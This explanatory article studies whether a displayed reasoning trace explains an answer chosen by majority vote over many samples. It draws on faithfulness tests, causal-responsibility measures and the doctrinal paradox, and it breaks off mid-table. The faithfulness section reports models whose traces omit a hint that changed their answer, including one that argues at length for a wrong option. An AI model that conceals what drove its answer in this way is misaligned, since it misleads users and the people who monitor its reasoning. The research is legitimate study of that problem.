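# Which reasoning trace explains an answer chosen by majority vote or search over many samples

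## One answer from many reasoning traces

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work through a hard question in writing before answering. The text of one attempt, including the final answer, is called a chain of thought, or trace. People read traces as explanations. A doctor who consults a model about a diagnosis wants to know which symptoms determined the answer, and an engineer monitoring a model for cheating looks for signs of it in the reasoning.

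Many answers, however, come from more than one attempt. A developer can run the model dozens of times on the same question and use a fixed procedure to reduce the attempts to one answer, and some commercial systems do this without showing the user. The user then gets the answer with a single trace (the displayed trace) or a summary. That trace may be a real part of the model's work and still leave out most of the reason the system returned this answer rather than another.

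### Sampling and choosing

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. That token joins the text and the cycle starts again. Drawing tokens in this way is called sampling, and a setting named temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest token. With temperature T, a token with score z_i gets the probability

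p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at some point in an arithmetic problem, at a temperature of 1, the model gives "multiply" a probability of 60%, "add" 30% and "subtract" 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding, and it should write the same trace every time. At ordinary temperatures the attempts diverge, because the model computes each token from the text so far, so a run that draws "add" continues from there. Two attempts can therefore share an opening and end in different answers, or reach the same answer by different arithmetic.

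Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this variation by sampling 40 traces per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and returning the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. In one of their examples, a problem about a woman who sells eggs, two sampled traces reach $18 by different steps, while another contains a mistake and reaches a different answer.

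An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many traces into one answer. That experiment used majority vote, also called self-consistency, which samples many traces and returns the most frequent final answer, even if fewer than half of the traces reach it. Majority vote needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Best-of-n sampling returns the one trace, out of n, that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is a model or program that scores a trace, a step or an answer. Tree search builds the reasoning step by step, branching at each step and keeping the branches with the best estimated value. The remaining option is an aggregator model, a language model that reads several traces and writes or picks the final answer.

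Here, "self-consistency" means only the majority vote. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term more broadly for any required relation between a model's outputs, for example that an answer should stay the same when the user voices a different opinion.

### Faithful, sound and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation. If the model used other reasons, the explanation's persuasiveness makes it more dangerous.

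Readers cannot tell whether a trace is faithful by reading it carefully, because they do not know how the model reached its answer. An answer key does not help either, because a wrong answer also has a cause, which a good explanation should reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg also preferred to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it differs from what the model did.

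A trace is sound when its steps are correct and support its answer, whether or not those steps produced the answer. A trace can have any one of the three properties without the other two.

A reasoning trace can be faithful without being correct or convincing. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. In a word problem, 30% of an invented people owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four sets. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% inside the trace and let the model continue. It computed 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly nearer. The resulting reasoning is wrong and would not convince a careful reader, but the altered step changed the answer, which is good evidence that the model was relying on the text.

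A trace can be sound without being faithful or plausible. For example, a model might copy the right answer from a note in its prompt and then write a correct proof that is too compressed for its reader to follow. The most familiar case is a trace that is only plausible. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, illustrates it with a medical question about what raises the risk of cancer. A hint in the prompt points to fish, the wrong option, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

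*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) found little evidence that a correct answer indicates a faithful trace. The paper mapped which earlier steps logically support each step of a trace, then measured how much the model's prediction of that step also depended on the rest of the earlier text. A large dependence means that the model is relying on material the stated argument does not use. Across math problems and questions that require several linked facts, this dependence had a weak or inconsistent association with correctness. When measured at the answer itself, however, it was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's prediction.

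### Two tests from 2023

Nobody can tell whether a reasoning trace is faithful just by reading it, so researchers change something and observe the effect. Much of the later work follows two experimental designs from 2023.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the biased-hint test. The experimenter asks a question once unchanged and once with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option A. Only runs in which the model switches to the suggested option count, because in those the experimenter has good reason to think that the cue made the difference. The score is the share of these runs in which the trace acknowledges the cue. Anthropic compares the setup to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and then checking whether the student's written reasoning mentions the note.

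Researchers still use the design, with refinements. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses only hints toward wrong answers and only questions the model gets right without a hint, so a switch to the hinted answer is hard to attribute to the model's own errors. It also favors open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. The test can show that a trace leaves out a known cause, but not that a trace mentioning the hint is accurate about everything else.

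Lanham and colleagues introduced the early-answering test, which needs no hint. The experimenter cuts a finished trace after its first sentence, its second and so on, and makes the model answer from each fragment. For example, a trace might write 5! as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 in its first line and multiply this out to 120 in its second. If the model answers 120 after only the first line, it didn't need the second line to reach the answer. When the answer stops changing long before the trace ends, the remaining text is probably post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after the conclusion was already fixed.

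Lanham and colleagues ran this test on eight multiple-choice tasks with a model of 175 billion parameters. The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model already scored 96% on the easiest of these sets without a trace, so a trace could improve its accuracy very little. Gains in accuracy don't fully explain how often the trace changed the answer, though. On a set of logic questions, the traces often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

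The test's inventors pointed out a gap in it. A model might reach its answer internally by certain steps and then write down those same steps, which would make the trace both post-hoc and faithful. A trace that the answer does depend on can also omit something important. The results therefore show how much the text mattered to the answer, but they don't establish that the text is a true account.

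### How faithful single traces are now

These experiments predate reasoning models, which are trained to produce long traces before answering. In 2025 Anthropic gave the hint test to two of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

Later results are higher and vary much more. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint toward a wrong option. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those traces. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. When the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, only 35.5% of the affected traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 79.4% when the prompt offered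 an answer from a stolen answer key.

The rise from 2025 does not show progress of the same size, because Young also retested DeepSeek R1 and got 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure for nominally the same model. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the two studies judged acknowledgment by different standards. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 runs gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. Any such percentage therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model. Despite these differences, a sizable minority of traces leave out a cause that the experimenter knows affected the answer.

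Young searched for hint-related keywords separately in the trace and in the answer text that a model writes for the user. The keywords appeared in roughly 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answer texts. Keyword matching is crude, but a gap that wide suggests that someone who reads only the answer text will usually miss an influence that the trace acknowledges.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test is too harsh, because a short text cannot list everything that influenced a large computation. They say a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. For one small model, under the professor hint, this changed the answer in roughly 20 to 40% of cases, so in those cases the trace had affected the answer even though it left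 out the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 traces per question, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and computed the chance that at least one of k such traces mentions the hint. For one model, again under the professor hint, that chance was close to 90% at k = 16. Two other models stayed below 50%, and more samples barely raised the chance when the hints were less conversational, such as an answer hidden in metadata. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but the measure rises with k whenever any traces mention the hint. If a model mentioned it in 13% of its traces on every question, the chance would reach 89% at k = 16, yet a user shown one trace at random would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. On either reading, traces that give the same answer to the same prompt can differ in what they disclose, so the choice of which trace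 to display affects what the reader learns.

### Two questions in one request

Someone who asks a system that samples many times to "explain this answer" may want to know why a given trace reached its answer (the trace question) or why the system returned the answer it did (the system question). This distinction and its names are not standard in the literature and are used here only to organize the material.

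When a system draws only one sample, it returns $18 because its only trace ended in $18. Anything left to explain is about that trace, so the system question adds nothing. The hint and early-answering tests were developed in this setting, and in their original form they address the trace question.

When a system draws several samples, a trace can be faithful without explaining the answer the system returns. Suppose the same trace, ending in $18, appears in two batches of five. In the first batch the other traces end in $18, $18, $26 and $26, so a majority vote returns $18. In the second they end in $18, $26, $26 and $26, so the vote returns $26. The trace has the same text and was generated the same way in both batches, so it is equally faithful in both and can't explain why the returned answers differ. Under other aggregation rules, the returned answer can also change while the trace stays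 the same. A verifier may score another trace higher, a tree search may rank a different branch first, or an aggregator model may be given another trace with a better argument.

An answer to the system question therefore has to mention the aggregation rule and the competing answers. A trace written in isolation contains neither, even if it is completely faithful about its own answer. Conversely, suppose that all three traces ending in $18 had copied the figure from a hint without saying so. The three-to-two vote would still fully explain why the system returned $18, but not why the model kept arriving at that figure.

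## What causes the answer of a majority vote

Majority vote is the simplest aggregation rule, and it depends only on the answer each trace ends in.

### The procedure

Wang and colleagues describe three steps. The developer first prompts the model with a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning and finishes with a sentence such as "The answer is 18". The developer then samples m traces instead of one. A small program splits each trace into a pair (r_i, a_i), where r_i is the reasoning and a_i is the final answer. In the last step the program discards the reasoning and returns the answer with the highest count:

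â = arg max_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

The term 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if trace i ends in the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. The arg max is the answer with the most votes.

Wang and colleagues call this "marginalizing out" the reasoning paths. In probability theory, to marginalize over something is to add up the probabilities of all the forms it could take, so that it drops out of the result. The chance that two dice total seven, for example, is the sum of the chances of the six combinations that make seven. In the same way, the chance that a model answers 72 is the sum of the chances of every trace it could write that ends in 72:

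P(a | question) = Σ_r P(r, a | question)

There are far too many possible traces to compute this sum directly, but the share of sampled traces that end in 72 estimates it. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the trace, which made almost no difference once they adjusted the probabilities for length.

A majority vote counts only final answers, so the reasoning in a trace can affect the outcome only through that trace's own answer. Rewriting the reasoning in every trace without changing the final answers would not change the result. A correct derivation counts as much as a mistaken one that happens to reach the same answer.

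### The method since 2022

Majority voting raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K by 18 points in 2022, when large models often failed grade-school problems on a single attempt. Code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the same generation, rose from 60.1% to 78.0% with a vote over 40 traces. UL2, a much smaller model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, probably because it so rarely reached the right answer.

Stronger models have less to gain on problems of this kind. Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with one trace and 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times as much compute. The smaller Flash-Lite model gained 0.4 points from 20 traces on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Loo had an aggregator model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting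 votes, so these figures only approximate the results of a plain vote, but no aggregation rule could have raised Pro's MATH-500 score by more than 2 points.

Voting is still common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches it as a standard technique and states that accuracy keeps rising with the number of traces, though with little gain beyond about 40. This holds only when the model's most common answer is right, and two experiments from 2026 measured what happens when it is wrong.

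Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, took majority votes over five traces per math problem, using two models with about one billion parameters or fewer. Greedy decoding gave the right answer but the vote gave a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the problems, depending on the model and the problem set. The vote still raised overall accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight settings, and lowered it by 3 points in the other.

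Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 traces for each of 198 graduate-level science questions and compared the vote with a single random trace. Voting reduced the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting raised accuracy a lot on a minority of questions. Neither experiment included a frontier model or a reasoning model, so the rates may be very different for those models.

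### Twenty traces on one problem

Suppose a developer samples 20 traces on this problem: "A school library has 8 shelves with 12 books on each. Students borrow a quarter of the books, including 10 novels. How many books are left on the shelves?" The correct answer is 72, and the traces are as follows.

| Final answer | Traces | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 6 | 8 × 12 = 96 books; a quarter of 96 is 24; 96 − 24 = 72 |
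| 72 | 3 | A quarter of 8 shelves is 2 shelves; the other 6 hold 6 × 12 = 72 |
| 72 | 2 | A quarter of 96 is 14 (wrong); 96 − 14 − 10 = 72 |
| 62 | 6 | A quarter of 96 is 24; 96 − 24 − 10 = 62 |
| 96 | 3 | 8 × 12 = 96, with nothing subtracted |

The six traces that end in 62 subtract the novels twice, since the 24 borrowed books already include them. Two of the traces that end in 72 make the same mistake but also miscalculate a quarter of 96 as 14, which is ten too few, so the two errors cancel.

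The vote returns 72, which received 11 votes. The other two answers received 6 and 3, so the margin over the runner-up is 5. Which of the traces caused the vote to return 72?

The usual first test of causation is the but-for test, which comes from the law. As *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) states it, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. If the developer deletes any one of the 11 winning traces, the count becomes 10 to 6 to 3 and the vote still returns 72. Deleting a losing trace can't help a rival answer either. Changing a winning trace's answer reduces the lead more than deleting the trace, but if one had ended in 62, the count would be 10 to 7 to 3 and 72 would still win. So no trace is a but-for cause of the answer.

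The answer still had causes. It was overdetermined, meaning that more causes were present than the outcome needed, so no single one was necessary. A group of traces can pass the but-for test even though each trace fails it alone. Deleting any six of the winning traces leaves 5 votes for 72 and 6 for 62, so the vote returns 62. The six traces in the first row of the table are one such group, so the first route as a whole is a but-for cause of the answer, although no single trace that follows it is.

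### Degrees of responsibility

A test that gives the answer "no" for every winning trace can't distinguish a close vote from a landslide. Chockler and Halpern address the same problem in elections in *Responsibility and Blame*. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0, changing one vote would not change the winner, so no voter is a but-for cause. If he wins 6 to 5, each of his six voters is a but-for cause.

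Their solution is to ask how far the actual situation is from one in which a given vote would have been decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this vote. The vote's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch to Mr. G, making the result 6–5, before any remaining vote for Mr. B became decisive. So k is 5 and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each voter for Mr. B has a degree of 1. In a 1,001–0 victory, the degree falls to 1/501. Any voters for Mr. G have a degree of 0. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people allot responsibility.

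The calculation for the library problem goes as follows. Pick any one of the 11 traces that end in 72.

1. With no other changes, switching this trace to 62 gives 10 to 7, so it is not decisive.
2. If one other winning trace had already switched to 62, the count would be 10 to 7, and switching this trace as well would give 9 to 8. The vote would still return 72.
3. If two others had already switched, the count would be 9 to 8, and switching this trace would give 8 to 9. The vote would return 62.

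So k is 2 and the trace's degree of responsibility is 1/3. The same holds for all 11 winning traces, including the two whose errors cancel. The 11 degrees add up to 11/3, which is more than 1, so they are not shares of a total.

When the margin is odd, the degree is 2 / (margin + 1), so it depends on how close the vote was, not on how many traces the developer sampled. A vote of 105 to 100 also has a margin of 5, so each of its winning traces has a degree of 1/3. When the margin is even, the degree can depend on how the system breaks ties.

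The figure also depends on which changes one allows. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, stresses that every causal claim of this kind is relative to a model, and that whoever builds the model decides which values a vote can take. The figure of 1/3 assumes that a trace could have ended in a different answer. If a trace could only be removed, four other traces for 72 would have to be removed before removing one more brought 72 level with 62. The degree would then be 1/5, or 1/6 if the system breaks ties in favor of 72. Allowing a different answer suits sampling better, because the developer always draws 20 traces and chance affects only what they contain.

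When there are three candidate answers, a trace that gave a losing answer can also be partly responsible for the winning one. Suppose again that two winning traces had ended in 62, making the count 9 to 8 to 3. If one of the traces that answered 96 had also ended in 62, the top two answers would tie. Under a tie rule that favors 62, that trace would be decisive, so by Chockler and Halpern's definition it too has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the answer 72. This makes some sense, because each trace that wrongly answered 96 was a vote the runner-up didn't get.

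How much a single trace matters varies a great deal in practice. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, five traces from Qwen-2.5-0.5B gave 3.8 different answers on average, and the winner had at most two of the five votes on 72% of the problems, compared with 47% for Gemma-3-1B. When the winner has at most two votes, each trace that voted for it has a degree of responsibility of 1, because switching that trace to one of the other answers would put that answer ahead. These votes also made up 80% to 90% of the cases in which voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one.

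Votes this small often end in ties, which the formula does not resolve. Yang and colleagues broke ties by summed log-probability, a measure of how likely the model was to write the traces. Bahuguna took the tied answer that came first alphabetically. After a tie, the explanation of the returned answer has to include the tie-breaking rule, which appears in none of the traces.

In the opposite case, a strong model answers an easy problem and all 15 traces agree. Then k is 7 and each trace has a degree of only 1/8. But any one of them, sampled alone, would have produced the same answer, so the vote made no difference.

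### What the vote converges on

Each trace matters less as the developer draws more of them. If 100 traces on the library problem divided in the same proportions, the vote would be 55 to 30 to 15, and each winning trace would have a degree of responsibility of 1/13. With 500 traces, the degree would be 1/63, and the result would depend almost entirely on how likely the model is to produce each answer.

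Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved a precise version of this. For a given question, let p(y) be the total probability of all the traces that end in the answer y. Let y* be the answer with the highest total, and let δ be its lead over the second most probable answer. The proof assumes that the traces are independent draws, that there is a limit on the length of an answer, so that the set A of possible answers is finite, and that a single answer has the highest probability. Then

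P(a vote over n traces does not return y*) ≤ |A| · exp(−nδ² / 2)

where |A| is the number of possible answers. The bound shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The vote can miss y* only if some rival answer gets at least as many votes. Each new trace raises y*'s lead over a given rival by 1 if it ends in y*, lowers it by 1 if it ends in the rival, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so on average the lead grows by at least δ per trace. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to sums of independent random quantities, limits the chance that the lead is still zero or negative after n traces to exp(−nδ²/2). Adding up this bound over all the rivals gives the factor |A|. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the developer kept adding traces forever, then with probability 1 the vote would choose y* from some point on.

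Suppose the model's true probabilities on the library problem are 55% for 72, 30% for 62 and 15% for 96, so that δ is 0.25. The theorem limits the chance of a result other than 72 to about 13% for 100 traces and about 0.6% for 200. For 20 traces the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information, but a direct estimate suggests that roughly one in ten batches of that size would return a different answer from 72.

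For a large batch, then, the best short explanation of the returned answer is that the model is more likely to write a trace ending in 72 than one ending in any other single answer. Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a particular event, such as one man's cancer. This explanation is closer to a general claim, because it explains why the model usually returns 72 on this question. A batch of 20 could have returned 62 instead, so its explanation also needs the particular event, that 11 of these traces ended in 72 and only 6 in 62.

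A reader who sees only the vote count can't be sure which answer the distribution favors. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the vote as an estimate of the distribution and derive a rule of thumb: for n traces, the gap between the top two vote shares should exceed 1.16/√n before one concludes, at roughly the 5% significance level, that the leading answer is the model's most probable one. For 20 traces the threshold is about 0.26, so the gap in the library problem, 11/20 − 6/20 = 0.25, falls just short. The rule is somewhat lenient because its derivation treats the two counts as independent, although a trace that votes for one answer can't vote for the other.

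Li and colleagues add that the distribution depends on temperature as well as on the model. Even when they drew enough traces for the vote to settle, its accuracy varied with temperature, so the most probable answer must have changed on some questions. An explanation such as "the model favors 72" is therefore incomplete without the sampling settings and the prompt.

The theorem does not guarantee that the winning answer is correct. Over a set of questions, accuracy converges on the share for which the model's most probable answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that this answer does not need a majority, so a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are spread out. Voting can also do worse than a single trace when many of the errors fall on the same answer. If a model gives the right answer with a probability of 20%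 and one particular wrong answer with a probability of 50%, a vote over 64 traces is almost never right. Bahuguna gives this explanation for the harm in his experiment, which used a test whose designers had deliberately made the wrong options plausible.

A large margin is therefore good evidence about why the system returned an answer, but much weaker evidence that the answer is right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's traces agreed on an answer, it was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was correct 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when its traces agreed least. Bahuguna also cites a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that tested two much stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions. The models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors were answers that they repeated across at least 80% of the rewordings of a question.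 The experiment reworded questions rather than resampling traces, so it is only indirect evidence about voting.

### Is each winning trace still part of the cause?

Someone could object that this understates the role of the individual trace. Each person who votes for the winner in a landslide is part of the cause of the result, and by the same reasoning each of the 11 traces is part of the cause of the answer 72.

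Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, describe the standard view in economics, that a vote causes a victory only if the result would have been different without it. Alvin Goldman and Richard Tuck reject this view and hold that a vote can be a cause by belonging to a set of votes that was sufficient for the victory, even if that vote was not necessary. In one of Tuck's examples, a police officer shoots and kills a robber, and a second officer would have shot the robber if the first had missed. The first officer's shot plainly caused the robber's death, even though it was not necessary for it.

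Goldman and Tuck disagree about which votes contribute to the result. Goldman counts a vote if it belongs to any minimally sufficient set, meaning a set that is just enough to win and would fall short without any one of its members, so every vote for the winner counts. Tuck counts only the votes in the set that settled the election, such as those cast in a roll call until one side has enough. If a candidate gets 6,000 of 9,999 votes, 4,000 would have sufficed, so a supporter who doesn't know the order of counting has a two-thirds chance of having been in the set that settled it.

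In the library problem, seven votes for 72 would have been enough to beat six for 62 and three for 96. On Goldman's view, all 11 traces that voted for 72 contributed to the answer. On Tuck's view, each has a 7/11 chance, or about 64%, of being among the seven that decided it, provided that the system counted them in some order. Goldman's account better fits systems that sample all their traces in parallel and count the votes at the end, because any order of counting gives the same result. Tuck's fits systems that sample traces one at a time and stop once the lead looks stable, a common way to save computation. In those systems, the traces drawn before the stop decide the answer, and no others are generated.

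Some writers on causation think Goldman's approach counts too many causes. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that in an 11–0 vote, if every group of six voters is a cause, each voter belongs to 252 causes. In the library problem, each winning trace would likewise belong to 210 groups of seven. The paper proposes instead that exactly one group of six is the cause, although nothing determines which. This would be of little use to someone who wants an explanation, because a system can't display a group that nothing identifies.

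Halpern's 2015 definition gives the objector most of what they want with fewer drawbacks. It defines a cause as a group of events such that changing all of them, and nothing else directly, would change the outcome, while changing only some of them would not. Any three of the 11 winning traces form such a group, since switching all three to 62 makes the vote 9 to 8 for 62, and switching only two does not change the answer. A single winning trace is then "part of a cause", which Halpern suggests is often what people mean when they call something a cause. Nick (2021), in *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, similarly regards voters as responsible through their membership in a group that makes a difference.

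The objection is right that each winning trace is part of the cause, so a system that displays one is showing the reader something relevant. But the comparison with elections gets some of its appeal from the idea of responsibility. Brennan and Sayre-McCord suspect this of Goldman's and Tuck's arguments, and mention the people who voted for Hitler in July 1932, who all seem to bear some responsibility for his success whether or not their votes were decisive. Traces are not moral agents, and without that association, saying that a trace was part of the cause means only that it supplied one of the 11 votes.

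Each of the 11 traces that ended in 72 is equally part of the cause of that answer, because each supplied a vote. This does not explain why the system returned 72 instead of 62, since the six traces that ended in 62 also supplied votes. The system returned 72 because more traces ended in it, which reflects the model's distribution over answers. A trace can also be part of the cause and still contain bad reasoning. If the system displayed one of the two traces that reached 72 through errors that cancel out, the reader would see part of the cause of the answer but a bad argument for it.

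## When traces agree on the answer but not on the reasons

The 11 traces that reached 72 in the library problem followed different routes, and at most six of the 20 traces used the same one. Differences in method matter little when the methods are valid, but disagreements about the facts matter more because the winning answer can then rest on reasons that most of the traces contradict.

### Nine traces on a building contract

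Suppose a homeowner sues a builder, and a lawyer asks a model whether the builder is liable. The builder is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the builder's work breached its terms. The developer samples nine traces, and in each one the model decides both points before answering. In a single trace, the model can find that the contract was invalid and still find that the work breached its terms.

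| Traces | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority of the nine | yes, 6 to 3 | yes, 6 to 3 | no, 6 to 3 |

The vote is 6 to 3 for "not liable". Yet six of the nine traces include a finding that there was a valid contract, and six include a finding that there was a breach. Someone who took the majority finding on each point would conclude that the builder is liable.

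If the system displays a winning trace, the lawyer sees only one ground, either no breach or no valid contract. Six of the nine traces contradict that ground. The trace may still faithfully explain its own answer, and its logic is sound. But neither ground could have won the vote alone, because each supplied only three votes, the same number as "liable" received.

### The doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma

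The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges, where it became known as the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) repeats an example from Kornhauser and Sager's 1993 paper, in which three judges decide a breach-of-contract claim. One judge finds both a contract and a breach, another finds only a contract, and the third finds only a breach. The defendant is not liable if the judges vote on the verdict, but is liable if they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results. *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager's admission that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" in such cases.

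*Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello, 2017) gives an example of this kind from the US Supreme Court, *Arizona v. Fulminante*. The law required the Court to revise the trial if the defendant's confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. Porello sets out the votes of three of the nine justices. Each condition had two votes, but only one justice accepted both.

List and Pettit argue that the problem can arise far beyond courts, in any group that forms an opinion on one question by answering others. They call the general form the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three vote against the sacrifice,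 although each condition has the support of two employees.

Voters can also agree on "yes" but disagree about the reasons. List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, imagines three legislators who all vote to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Each legislator rejects the other two's reasons. Traces that all reach the same answer can differ in the same way, so a unanimous answer does not show that the displayed trace gives the usual reason for it.

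### Why no rule avoids the problem entirely

List and Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting could turn individual judgments into a coherent set of collective ones. They considered groups of at least two individuals who judge at least two independent claims, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. Each individual's judgments are complete (the individual accepts either a claim or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the individual also accepts whatever follows from the accepted claims, if it is one of the claims under consideration). They proved that no rule always gives collective judgments with these same three properties while meeting three further conditions:

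- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: the result does not depend on which individual holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a claim depends only on the individual judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The nine traces are enough to prove the theorem for groups of nine. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q "there was a breach". Six traces accept P, six accept Q, and six accept "not both P and Q". Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the rule accepts a claim depends only on how many traces accept it, so the rule must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept "not P", "not Q" and "both P and Q", which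 is also a contradiction.

An ordinary majority vote over traces avoids the contradiction by counting votes on only one claim, the final answer. List describes this as shrinking the agenda, because the group decides the conclusion and takes no position on the reasons. He calls the result an "incompletely theorized" decision, a term he borrows from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The reasons in the displayed trace therefore come from one sample, not from the group.

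A group can also avoid the problem by dropping anonymity and adopting one member's judgments as its own, as some organizations do when they give a director the final say. Showing a single trace as the explanation is similar, except that the vote, rather than that one trace, determined the answer.

A group can also drop completeness and leave some claims undecided. List and Pettit report that, with k claims, the group's judgments are always consistent if each one needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Fewer than 1/k of the members then dissent from any accepted claim, so at least one member must accept all of them. For contract, breach and liability, k is 3 and the threshold is more than two thirds. Six of nine traces is exactly two thirds, so this rule would leave all three claims undecided.

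### Voting on the premises

The remaining option is to drop systematicity and treat some claims as premises. The premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, which gives "liable" for the nine traces. The ordinary vote on final answers is the conclusion-based procedure.

When a conclusion needs every premise, the two procedures can disagree only if the vote on answers rejects the conclusion. Camps and colleagues show this algebraically. Let x be the share of traces that accept both premises, y the share that accept only the contract, and z the share that accept only the breach. The conclusion-based procedure returns "liable" when x > 1/2. The premise-based procedure returns it when x + y > 1/2 and x + z > 1/2, which is always true when x > 1/2. So if a vote on answers returns "liable", most traces accept both premises, and any winning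 trace states grounds that the majority shares. When one reason out of several is enough, as in the habitat example, the procedures can disagree only if the vote on answers returns "yes".

Premise voting makes the grounds for a decision public, and Bovens and Rabinowicz note in *Democracy and Argument* that this makes the decision easier to contest. But it does not produce a typical line of reasoning. Porello points out that only a minority of the judges infer the verdict from the premises. Among the nine traces, only the three that lost the vote on answers make this inference.

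### Which procedure is more often right?

Bovens and Rabinowicz compared the procedures in a model where each voter judges each premise correctly with the same probability p, above one half, and all these judgments are independent. They distinguished reaching the right conclusion from reaching it for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake on either premise.

Premise voting is better at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. Conclusion voting does so only when a single majority is right about both premises, and premise voting then succeeds too, because a majority is right about each premise. Premise voting can also succeed when one majority is right about the contract and a different majority is right about the breach.

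The comparison is less one-sided if only the answer matters. Suppose that nine traces each judge each premise correctly 65% of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas then give these chances of a correct answer:

| The facts | Vote on premises | Vote on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Valid contract and breach | 69% | 32% |
| Only one of the two | 86% | 97% |
| Neither | 97% | over 99% |

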